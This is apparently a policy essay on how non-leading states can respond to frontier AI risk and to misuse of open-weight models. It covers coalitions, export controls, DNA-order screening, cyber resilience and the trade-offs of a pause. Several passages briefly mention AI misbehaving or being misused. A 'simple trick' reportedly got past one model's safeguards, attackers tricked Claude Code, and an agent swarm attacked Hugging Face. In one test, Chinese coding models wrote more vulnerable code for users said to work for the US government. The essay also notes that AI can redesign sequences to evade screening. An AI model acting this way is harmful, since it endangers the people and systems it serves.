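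*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal linked to the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, describes an agreement that could start without either superpower. It responds to the worry that a middle power will otherwise have to side with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. Members would restrict AI-related trade with outsiders and punish dangerous research with tighter export controls, then sanctions and embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would act in unison so that no single country takes all the retaliation. As more states joined, the economic penalty for staying out would grow, until even a superpower might prefer to join and turn the pressure on its rival.

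The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. On rough current figures, the countries behind the September call, together with the rest of the EU, produce about a quarter of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. Adding India would meet the population threshold. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries, few of which have shown much interest in superintelligence.

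In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This threat is hard to believe against two nuclear powers, and it could frighten off the governments that the coalition needs to recruit first. By the proposal's own account, timing is also critical, because even complete isolation may not deter a superpower once it believes that superintelligence is within reach. The coalition would therefore have to form while the danger still looks distant to most voters, and ask them to give up trade to prevent it.

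### What the sceptics expect

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks much of this is misdirected. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to the national interests of these countries. In his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, he has argued that the conditions for preventive international governance may never come about, and in March 2026 he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

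Leicht is more worried that non-leading states will lose access to the best models. On 13 May 2026, his *Cut Off* predicted that access would soon be scarce and selective. This happened a month later, on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US person, including the company's own foreign employees. The government gave no detailed written reason, but presented oral evidence that a simple trick could get around Fable's safeguards, according to News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026). Anthropic had widened foreign access to Mythos less than two weeks before the order, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026). The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later lifted both restrictions.

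This showed how quickly Washington could retaliate if it wanted to, although it wasn't retaliation, because nobody had threatened the United States. Under the June order, even AISI's testers would have needed an exemption.

Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by how far the best systems lead cheap alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States has both the motive and the means to keep its best systems to itself. The frontier view is also most plausible in that case, because near-frontier models add comparatively little to the risk. States would thus have the most reason to influence the leading companies just when the US government could most easily shut them out. This is the most serious problem for anyone who hopes to restrain the frontier from outside, and it is why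 Winter-Levy and colleagues advise states to seek a place in the supply chain now, before they know which future they will get.

A coalition also has to hold together. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) warns that middle powers differ in their interests and values, and that both superpowers may try to thwart them. South Korea's memory chips would make it one of the most valuable members, but it is aligning itself with Washington to build leverage, according to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026).

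The sceptics' alternative is to get good at using AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That requires reliable access to the models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that countries build data centres, which the leading companies badly need, in return for guaranteed access. According to Reed, who interviewed him, Leicht has also proposed that allied democracies build frontier models of their own, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

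If the frontier view is right, both ideas could also add to the risk. Extra data centres would ease the chip shortage at the companies where control might fail. A shared laboratory would give its owners a direct say over what it trains, which no other option here offers, but it would also be one more place where an accident could start. Forethought has published a plan with a similar tension. Democracies would use America's need for allies against China to secure access, and later to limit how superintelligence is used, but by then the United States might no longer need them.

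The danger of retaliation depends heavily on what a state asks for. Threatening to withhold lithography machines could provoke it, but asking to see a company's test results is unlikely to. Most governments have no such machines to withhold. They could lend a few engineers to a testing institute that already has access, or press for its findings to be shared with other countries, without putting their own access at much risk. This would give them a better chance of hearing about trouble inside a company before it reached their own networks, though it would not stop a training run.

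## What non-leading states can do about published weights

If the diffusion view is right, access to a laboratory gives a state only a brief advantage, because a similar model will be free to download within months. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, and the people who want to misuse it may live abroad. A government can ban the model, but a ban would mainly stop people who obey the law. Anthropic made this argument against an American ban, saying that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

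Suppose 1% of the hackers who might attack a country live there. A ban on published weights that stopped all of them would prevent about 1% of the attacks. Making the country's hospitals half as easy to break into would halve the number of successful break-ins there, wherever the attackers lived.

A ban could also hurt lawful users badly. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3. The model received government funding and was Japan's largest when it came out in March. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on Chinese weights and everything derived from them would remove both models.

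Some people want restrictions anyway. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews are ineffective if a model that fails one stays available. A ban would at least make reputable hosting companies drop the model. That matters for the largest models because, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, running them at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

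### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The published file is a poor chokepoint. An American rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule did not cover open-weight models. Controlling those would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. Just Security objects that this would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

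Chips are easier to control than published weights, but the results have been modest. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that chip controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models.

Governments can still intervene in the decision to publish, and for most of the strongest open-weight models the Chinese government can control that decision. Webster writes that it can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. According to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance in July 2026 about limits on sending weights abroad. The ministry later proposed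 new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

Japan and Singapore can't use this control themselves, and might not want China to use it either, since their own models depend on Chinese weights. Most of what they can do comes later, between the model and its victims. No single measure there is reliable, but several weak ones can add up:

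share of attempts that succeed = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

Each *s* is the share of the remaining attempts that one measure stops. Three measures that each stop 30% of attempts let 34% through, and five let 17% through. Real measures do somewhat worse, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.

### Testing and common standards

One advantage of published weights for a small state is that its officials can download and test the model without asking permission. Testing a closed model requires the developer's permission, and sometimes its government's. The US government had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Such a request could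 not have stopped AISI from testing GLM-5.2 once its weights were public.

Tests after publication can warn defenders but can't affect the release. Testers can affect it only if they get the model before publication, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July, and if the developer is willing to act on what they find. The American government's voluntary testing programme doesn't provide such early tests for Chinese open-weight models. White House officials told American companies in August that it would not cover those models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

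A common standard for what developers must test before they publish would reach further than any one country's tests. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard. The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. The French company Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, had reportedly committed to the code. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has started drafting its own rules for releasing and reusing open models.

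Non-leading states could help make these rules compatible. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, said in September that countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting despite regulating AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks testing would have to include China to be effective, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also be a victim. A sensible first step would be an agreement that every developer tries to remove its own model's safeguards before publishing the weights, and shares the results with other countries' testers. The weakness of any such standard is that a single capable developer that hasn't agreed to it can still publish.

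### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Most people have to rent the hardware for the largest models, so a government can require data centres on its territory to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips and to cut off those who use them for attacks. It can also ask sites that distribute weights to remove copies that people have deliberately made more dangerous.

No non-leading state appears to run a national programme of this kind for open-weight models. The closest example is in the United States, where Lawfare says there are moves to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But such a rule would punish a host for where a model came from, even if its customers used the model only for harmless work such as sorting invoices.

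Even a well-designed identity-check rule would miss many attacks. A full run of AISI's network attack with V4-Pro cost about a dollar, which a cloud provider looking for unusually large customers would never notice. Attackers can also rent chips in another country or run a smaller model at home. Identity checks are therefore most useful against long campaigns that use a lot of computing power, such as Vapor Panda's.

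### Orders for synthetic DNA

Even with a model's instructions, someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually has to order pieces of DNA from a company that makes them to specification. Screening means the company checks who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous, then refuses or reports suspicious orders.

In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance on this for "all users and providers operating in the UK". In August 2026, ministers were considering a law that would require companies to verify their customers and report worrying requests to the authorities, according to people familiar with the plans cited in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

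Governments have three main ways to get companies to screen. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares them for the EU, and Britain and the United States provide examples:

| Approach | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Britain since 2024 | Companies can ignore it |
| Condition for receiving public money | The American policy for federally funded science | Privately funded buyers |
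| Legal requirement | The law Britain is considering | Suppliers abroad |

Congress could close the gap in the American policy, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that the text of a suitable law already exists.

Screening synthetic DNA orders is relatively cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software has lowered the cost a lot. The ratio depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose screening costs £10 million a year and a pandemic would cost £200 billion. Screening would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 20,000, and would return £3.50 per £1 if it cut that chance by about 1 in 5,700. The UK government has said that easier access to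 synthetic DNA may cause only a "small increase" in risk, but screening could still give a good return because the possible loss is so large.

AI may also make screening less effective. Most systems compare an order with a list of known pathogens and toxins. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on the list but still does the same harm, or help someone split a dangerous design into harmless-looking pieces. Under an American standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026, companies were to check what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before that date, the government still hadn't published the promised guidance on how to do this.

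Even if 90% of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who finds out which ones don't may also succeed every time. National laws therefore protect much better if they get foreign suppliers to screen too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could do this by requiring screening from any foreign company that wants to sell to American laboratories. The EU could try the same. New Zealand, which is also working on screening, has a much smaller market and would do better to adopt the rules of a larger one.

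### Patches, safer settings and help for small organisations

The most direct measure against cyberattacks is to make targets harder to break into. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that meet a short list of basic requirements, including safe settings, limits on access, and installing critical security updates within 14 days of release. A firm can meet these requirements without having a security team or knowing which model an attacker will use.

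The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, though the government requires it for some contracts, and only a small minority of British firms have a certificate. It also doesn't help when there is no patch to install. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November had no known patch, so a hospital could install every update on the day it came out and still be exposed. A government could pay for people to maintain the open-source software that its hospitals rely on. It could also pay to put old scanners that will never get an update on a separate network, so that a break-in through someone's email doesn't reach them.

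Defenders also need good models, and a non-leading state can suddenly lose access to the closed ones. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it responded to Washington's June order by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. Scientific American observed that defenders were using the same kind of system to find and fix weaknesses. Fable came back on 1 July, but in mid-July Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A national security team should therefore keep a capable open-weight model ready on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off, even though it may be some months behind the closed models.

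### Reporting and recovery

After an attack, a quick report lets officials warn other likely victims. Since May 2025, Australian businesses with a turnover above A$3 million have had 72 hours to report any ransom they pay to hackers. This reveals some attacks that firms would prefer to hide. But the rule covers only payments, so it misses attacks where the firm refuses to pay or a foreign spy quietly copies its secrets. Smaller businesses, which often have the weakest protection, don't have to report.

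Reports from victims are especially important for open-weight models, because the developer has no record of the attack. Even the victim may not know which model the attacker used. A reporting form could ask for technical traces so that a central team can compare cases, as CrowdStrike did when it linked attacks in several countries to one group.

States may also not learn of serious incidents abroad. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Other countries hear about such an incident only if someone in China chooses to tell them.

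Recovery requires no foreign cooperation. If a hospital can reopen in 3 days with offline copies of its records but needs 30 without them, the copies prevent nine-tenths of the lost time. They are equally useful after a fire or a failed software update.

### What a state can do alone

Most of these measures protect the country that pays for them. A Norwegian hospital with good backups recovers faster even if no other country has changed anything. Slowing development at the frontier, by contrast, achieves little unless the leading companies all slow down.

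Protecting one country can send attackers elsewhere. A criminal who finds Norwegian firms too difficult may try Portuguese ones, so some of the harm Norway avoids falls on other countries. This displacement should become less common as AI lets one operator attack many targets at once instead of choosing between them.

Some dangers still cross borders whatever a country does at home. The clearest example is a pandemic that begins elsewhere. Even if Australia screened DNA orders perfectly, someone could order dangerous sequences in a country without screening, and the resulting virus could arrive by plane. Software poses a milder version of this problem, because a country's hospitals may depend on a foreign cloud service or volunteer to fix a flaw. To reduce these dangers, a state has to persuade or help others. Giving foreign DNA suppliers free screening software and technical support may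 protect it more than tightening its own rules again.

### How much resilience can achieve

Critics of resilience can reasonably say that it is slow and expensive, and weakest where the possible harm is greatest. Resilience would be hardest to achieve against a new virus. If each infected person would infect *R* others without any countermeasures, the share of infections that a country must prevent for an outbreak to shrink is more than:

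1 − 1/R

To stop an outbreak of a virus with an *R* of 3 from growing, a country has to cut transmission by two-thirds. Masks, cleaner air and isolation might achieve this for a while, but the country would have to keep it up until a vaccine arrived, which could take years, while people went on producing food and electricity.

But resilience also protects against dangers that controls on open weights would miss. Patches and backups help against people who misuse a closed model, as the attackers who tricked Claude Code did. They also help if someone steals a closed model's weights, or if criminals use no AI at all.

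This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, because a country can start with cheap improvements and recover from many of the attacks it fails to stop. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because stockpiles and early detection could save many lives but can't make it safe to publish a model that lets a novice start a pandemic. A government that takes that possibility seriously should work on screening and stockpiles now, and still press developers to withhold any such model.

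## How action on one danger changes the other

A government's work on one danger may partly undo its work on the other. A pause at the frontier gives people time to study dangerous systems, but it also lets companies that are behind catch up. Withholding weights keeps a capability from attackers but leaves everyone else dependent on the company that owns the model.

### A pause and the companies behind the leaders

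On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports that it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), partly so that society could develop security measures. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not an immediate slowdown.

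The request addresses followers only through the word "international". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the reasoning: no company or country can slow things down alone. The request doesn't mention open weights, although The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that several of the same companies had championed open models days earlier.

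In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

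In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. On open weights, he had already asked in July for mandatory tests instead of a ban.

Suppose open-weight models are 4 months behind the most capable models, and the leading developers pause development. If open-weight developers keep their pace, they catch up after 4 months. In a longer pause they would take the lead, and the next dangerous capability could appear first in a model that anyone can download.

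The followers may slow down, though, because they learn a lot from the leaders' models. The table covers one capability that the leaders would have reached in 2 months without a pause. In the second and third rows, the leaders pause for 6 months. In the third row, the followers also work at half speed until the pause ends.

| | Closed leaders reach it | Open-weight followers reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
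| No pause | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Pause, followers keep their pace | Month 8 | Month 6 | −2 months |
| Pause, followers slow to half speed | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 month |

If the followers keep their pace, attackers get the capability in month 6 with or without a pause, but the pause removes the defenders' 4 months of warning. If the followers slow down, the pause delays attackers by 3 months, but defenders with access to the leading models get the capability only 1 month before them. The extra 3 months help a hospital that can use them for updates and backups, but a pause can hurt a defender who needs the leading model to find flaws. Amodei would use the lead for safety research inside the companies, while defenders are counting on the same months for patching.

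ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much followers depend on leaders. Chinese models trail American ones by about 6 to 7 months. IFP calculated that with 16 times the computing power, the top American companies should lead by about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk prefers "drafting" to "distillation", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, because followers also copy proven methods and buy the same training data later at a lower price.

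We can't work out from these estimates how fast followers would move during a pause, so the half speed in the table is a guess. Followers could keep learning from models the leaders had already released, so they would probably slow down little at first and most as they drew level and had nothing left to copy. Overtaking the leaders should be harder than catching up, so a long pause should be somewhat less risky than the second row suggests.

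Companies could instead keep building and delay only the release of finished models. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the lead better, because a six-month delay would leave followers without new models to learn from for about six months. Defenders with early access would also gain time. But a release delay would not reduce dangers inside the company, where the strongest models would be in use for longer before outsiders could examine them.

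The fear of losing also makes any pause harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a possible need to slow down but can't risk doing so alone. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace. The state newspaper China Daily compared the American companies' proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. A follower that sees a slowdown as a way to keep it behind has little reason to join it or to withhold weights.

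### Restricting open models or supporting them

Withholding near-frontier weights would slow misuse, but it would send customers to the few companies that sell access. If DeepSeek closed its best models, customers who have to keep data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot, as the Russian business magazine Inc. notes. If those companies closed theirs too, a hospital would have to send its records abroad or use an older model. It could also lose access to the foreign model overnight, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

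Restriction can also concentrate power. IFP describes how a company that automated its research might keep its best models for itself while the public used much weaker ones. That could give the company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. IFP calls this speculative, but according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman names concentration of power as one of two major risks, alongside loss of control.

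Open models work against such concentration by keeping prices low. Any company with servers can host them, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Without that competition, the leaders could charge more and buy more chips, which would speed up the race that proponents of the frontier view warn about. The followers might speed up too. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because it's hard to make money from models that people can download for free. If they sold access instead, they could spend more on training.

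This argument for open weights is strongest while the lag is short. A free model a few months behind limits what a leading company can charge, but it would do little to restrain a company that was years ahead.

A government that supports open models to become more independent faces the opposite trade-off. Its ministries can keep a working model whatever the US government decides, and more companies can compete, but attackers get the same model. The independence is also incomplete, because a country that relies on foreign models has to trust training it can't check. Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The Manhattan Institute cites a test in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government, though it acknowledges there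 is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

It could avoid this by building its own open model with allies, but that would add another follower. A coalition that published near-frontier weights while asking the leaders to pause would help close the lead that makes a pause acceptable to them.

Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. This is too strong for hacking, because a law could allow publication and pay for better defences. The argument is much harder to rebut for a model that could help a novice start a pandemic.

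### Chip controls and action against distillation

Restricting chips and distillation slows followers, which gives leaders more room to pace themselves and defenders more time before open weights appear. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If patching stays as slow as Anthropic's open-source figures suggest, 69% of vulnerable systems would still be exposed after 4 months, but only 11% after 24. A lead that long would therefore help defenders a great deal if they could start patching at the beginning of it.

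It is less clear whether such a lead is achievable, and Anthropic would profit from it. The Decoder reports that in February the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk cites early evidence that Anthropic's newer defences may have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But when an agent edits files on a customer's machine, the customer can still see what it does, and a follower can check the resulting code by running it. That makes programming hard to protect, and it is the skill that matters most for both automated AI research and hacking.

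The chip controls also have exceptions. In July 2026 the US allowed approved Chinese buyers to purchase some of Nvidia's H200 chips with a 25% surcharge but blocked the newer Blackwell chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

Even if the controls worked perfectly, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another, and nothing would oblige them to use their longer lead for safety. Countries that build on Chinese open models would get weaker ones, and the wider gap would concentrate power further. If the Netherlands or Japan helped tighten the controls, it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as access for its testers.

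### Dividing a small team

A government with only a few officials for all this needs some way to decide where to put them. A simple rule is:

expected benefit = size of the loss × reduction in its probability that the state can achieve

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster at the frontier would do 10 units of harm, and a team of officials could reduce its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.0001, or 0.001 units. A disaster caused by misuse of open weights would do 1 unit of harm, but the same team could reduce its probability by 0.5 percentage points. That expected benefit is 1 × 0.005, or 0.005 units. The team would do five times as much good by working on misuse, even though a misuse disaster would do a tenth as much harm.

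The order would reverse if the state joined a coalition that increased the effectiveness of its frontier work more than fivefold. It would also reverse if the frontier loss exceeded 50 units, and someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone may well put the loss higher than that.

The least certain input is how much a small state can reduce the probability of a disaster at the frontier. Officials can count patched systems and time how long a hospital takes to recover from an attack, but they have hardly any record of small states changing what a foreign company trains. The figure of 0.01 percentage points could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Before assigning most of its staff to frontier risk, a government should be able to say which company decision it hopes to change and why the company would listen.

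The calculation also has to include side effects. Suppose the frontier work helped bring about a pause, and the pause raised the probability of the misuse disaster by 0.1 percentage points because defenders lost time with the leading models. Expected harm from misuse would rise by 1 × 0.001 = 0.001, cancelling the entire benefit.

The rule applies to the next official a government assigns, not necessarily to the whole team. The first person to work on hospital backups may prevent much more harm than the twentieth, so it can make sense to assign officials to misuse first and to the frontier later.

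### Measures that help with both dangers

A state can avoid part of this choice by picking work that is useful wherever the danger lies. IFP's criteria for early measures are a good starting point. Among other things, a measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, and it should not disadvantage companies and countries that are more cautious.

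Independent testers fit these criteria well. The people who test a closed model before release can test an open-weight model the day it appears, with many of the same tools. If a company cuts off their access, they can still do useful work on open-weight models. But testing can be expensive. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Many small states couldn't match that and would do better to share an institute or send staff to an existing one.

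Incident response is also useful against both dangers. Hugging Face had to respond to its break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and it would have done the same if a criminal had been running a downloaded model. A national response team therefore doesn't have to predict which kind of attack will come first.

Protecting the leaders' weights from theft also helps with both dangers. A thief who published a frontier model's weights would nearly eliminate the lag between frontier and open-weight models, and a rival could use the weights for its own research. IFP recommends common security guidelines to prevent such theft. Most non-leading states have no frontier weights to protect, but those that host foreign companies' data centres could make the guidelines a condition of building there.

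Other measures each help mainly with one danger. Evaluators embedded in a company can't see what people do with downloaded models, and a hospital's offline backups don't make a training run safer.

### Strategies that combine the two

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes one plan for both dangers. The plan relies on deterrence at the frontier. If a country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and that threat should discourage anyone from trying. For terrorists and other rogue actors, the plan relies on nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards against misuse. It also aims to keep a country competitive, for example by making more chips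 at home.

Critics have focused on the deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies might miss a decisive advance or raise a false alarm. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that rivals would have to act earlier than the plan suggests, because they might not have enough time once AI was rapidly improving itself.

The two halves of the plan can also work against each other. Guarding weights keeps them from terrorists, but the secrecy gives rivals more reason to fear what is being built and sabotage it early. Most non-leading states couldn't carry out such sabotage, though they might host a data centre that someone else attacks. They could also help track chips that pass through their ports.

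In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on law instead. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that includes testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He would keep export controls so that followers can't take advantage of the slower pace. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

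The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American companies from competition law so they could cooperate on safety and against distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Publishing these models would counter the concentration of power that cooperation among leading companies might bring. But the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to release. These two requirements would conflict if the best Chinese open-weight model were dangerous.

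IFP's version of pacing seems the most promising, because it gives companies something useful to do during a slowdown. Governments would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, society's defences or new uses for existing models. The slowdown could help with patching as well as with control inside the company, as long as companies gave defenders priority. Nobody has set the thresholds yet. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes collaborate on guidelines for managing these risks and ways to verify compliance, and a state could contribute to that work without having a leading developer.
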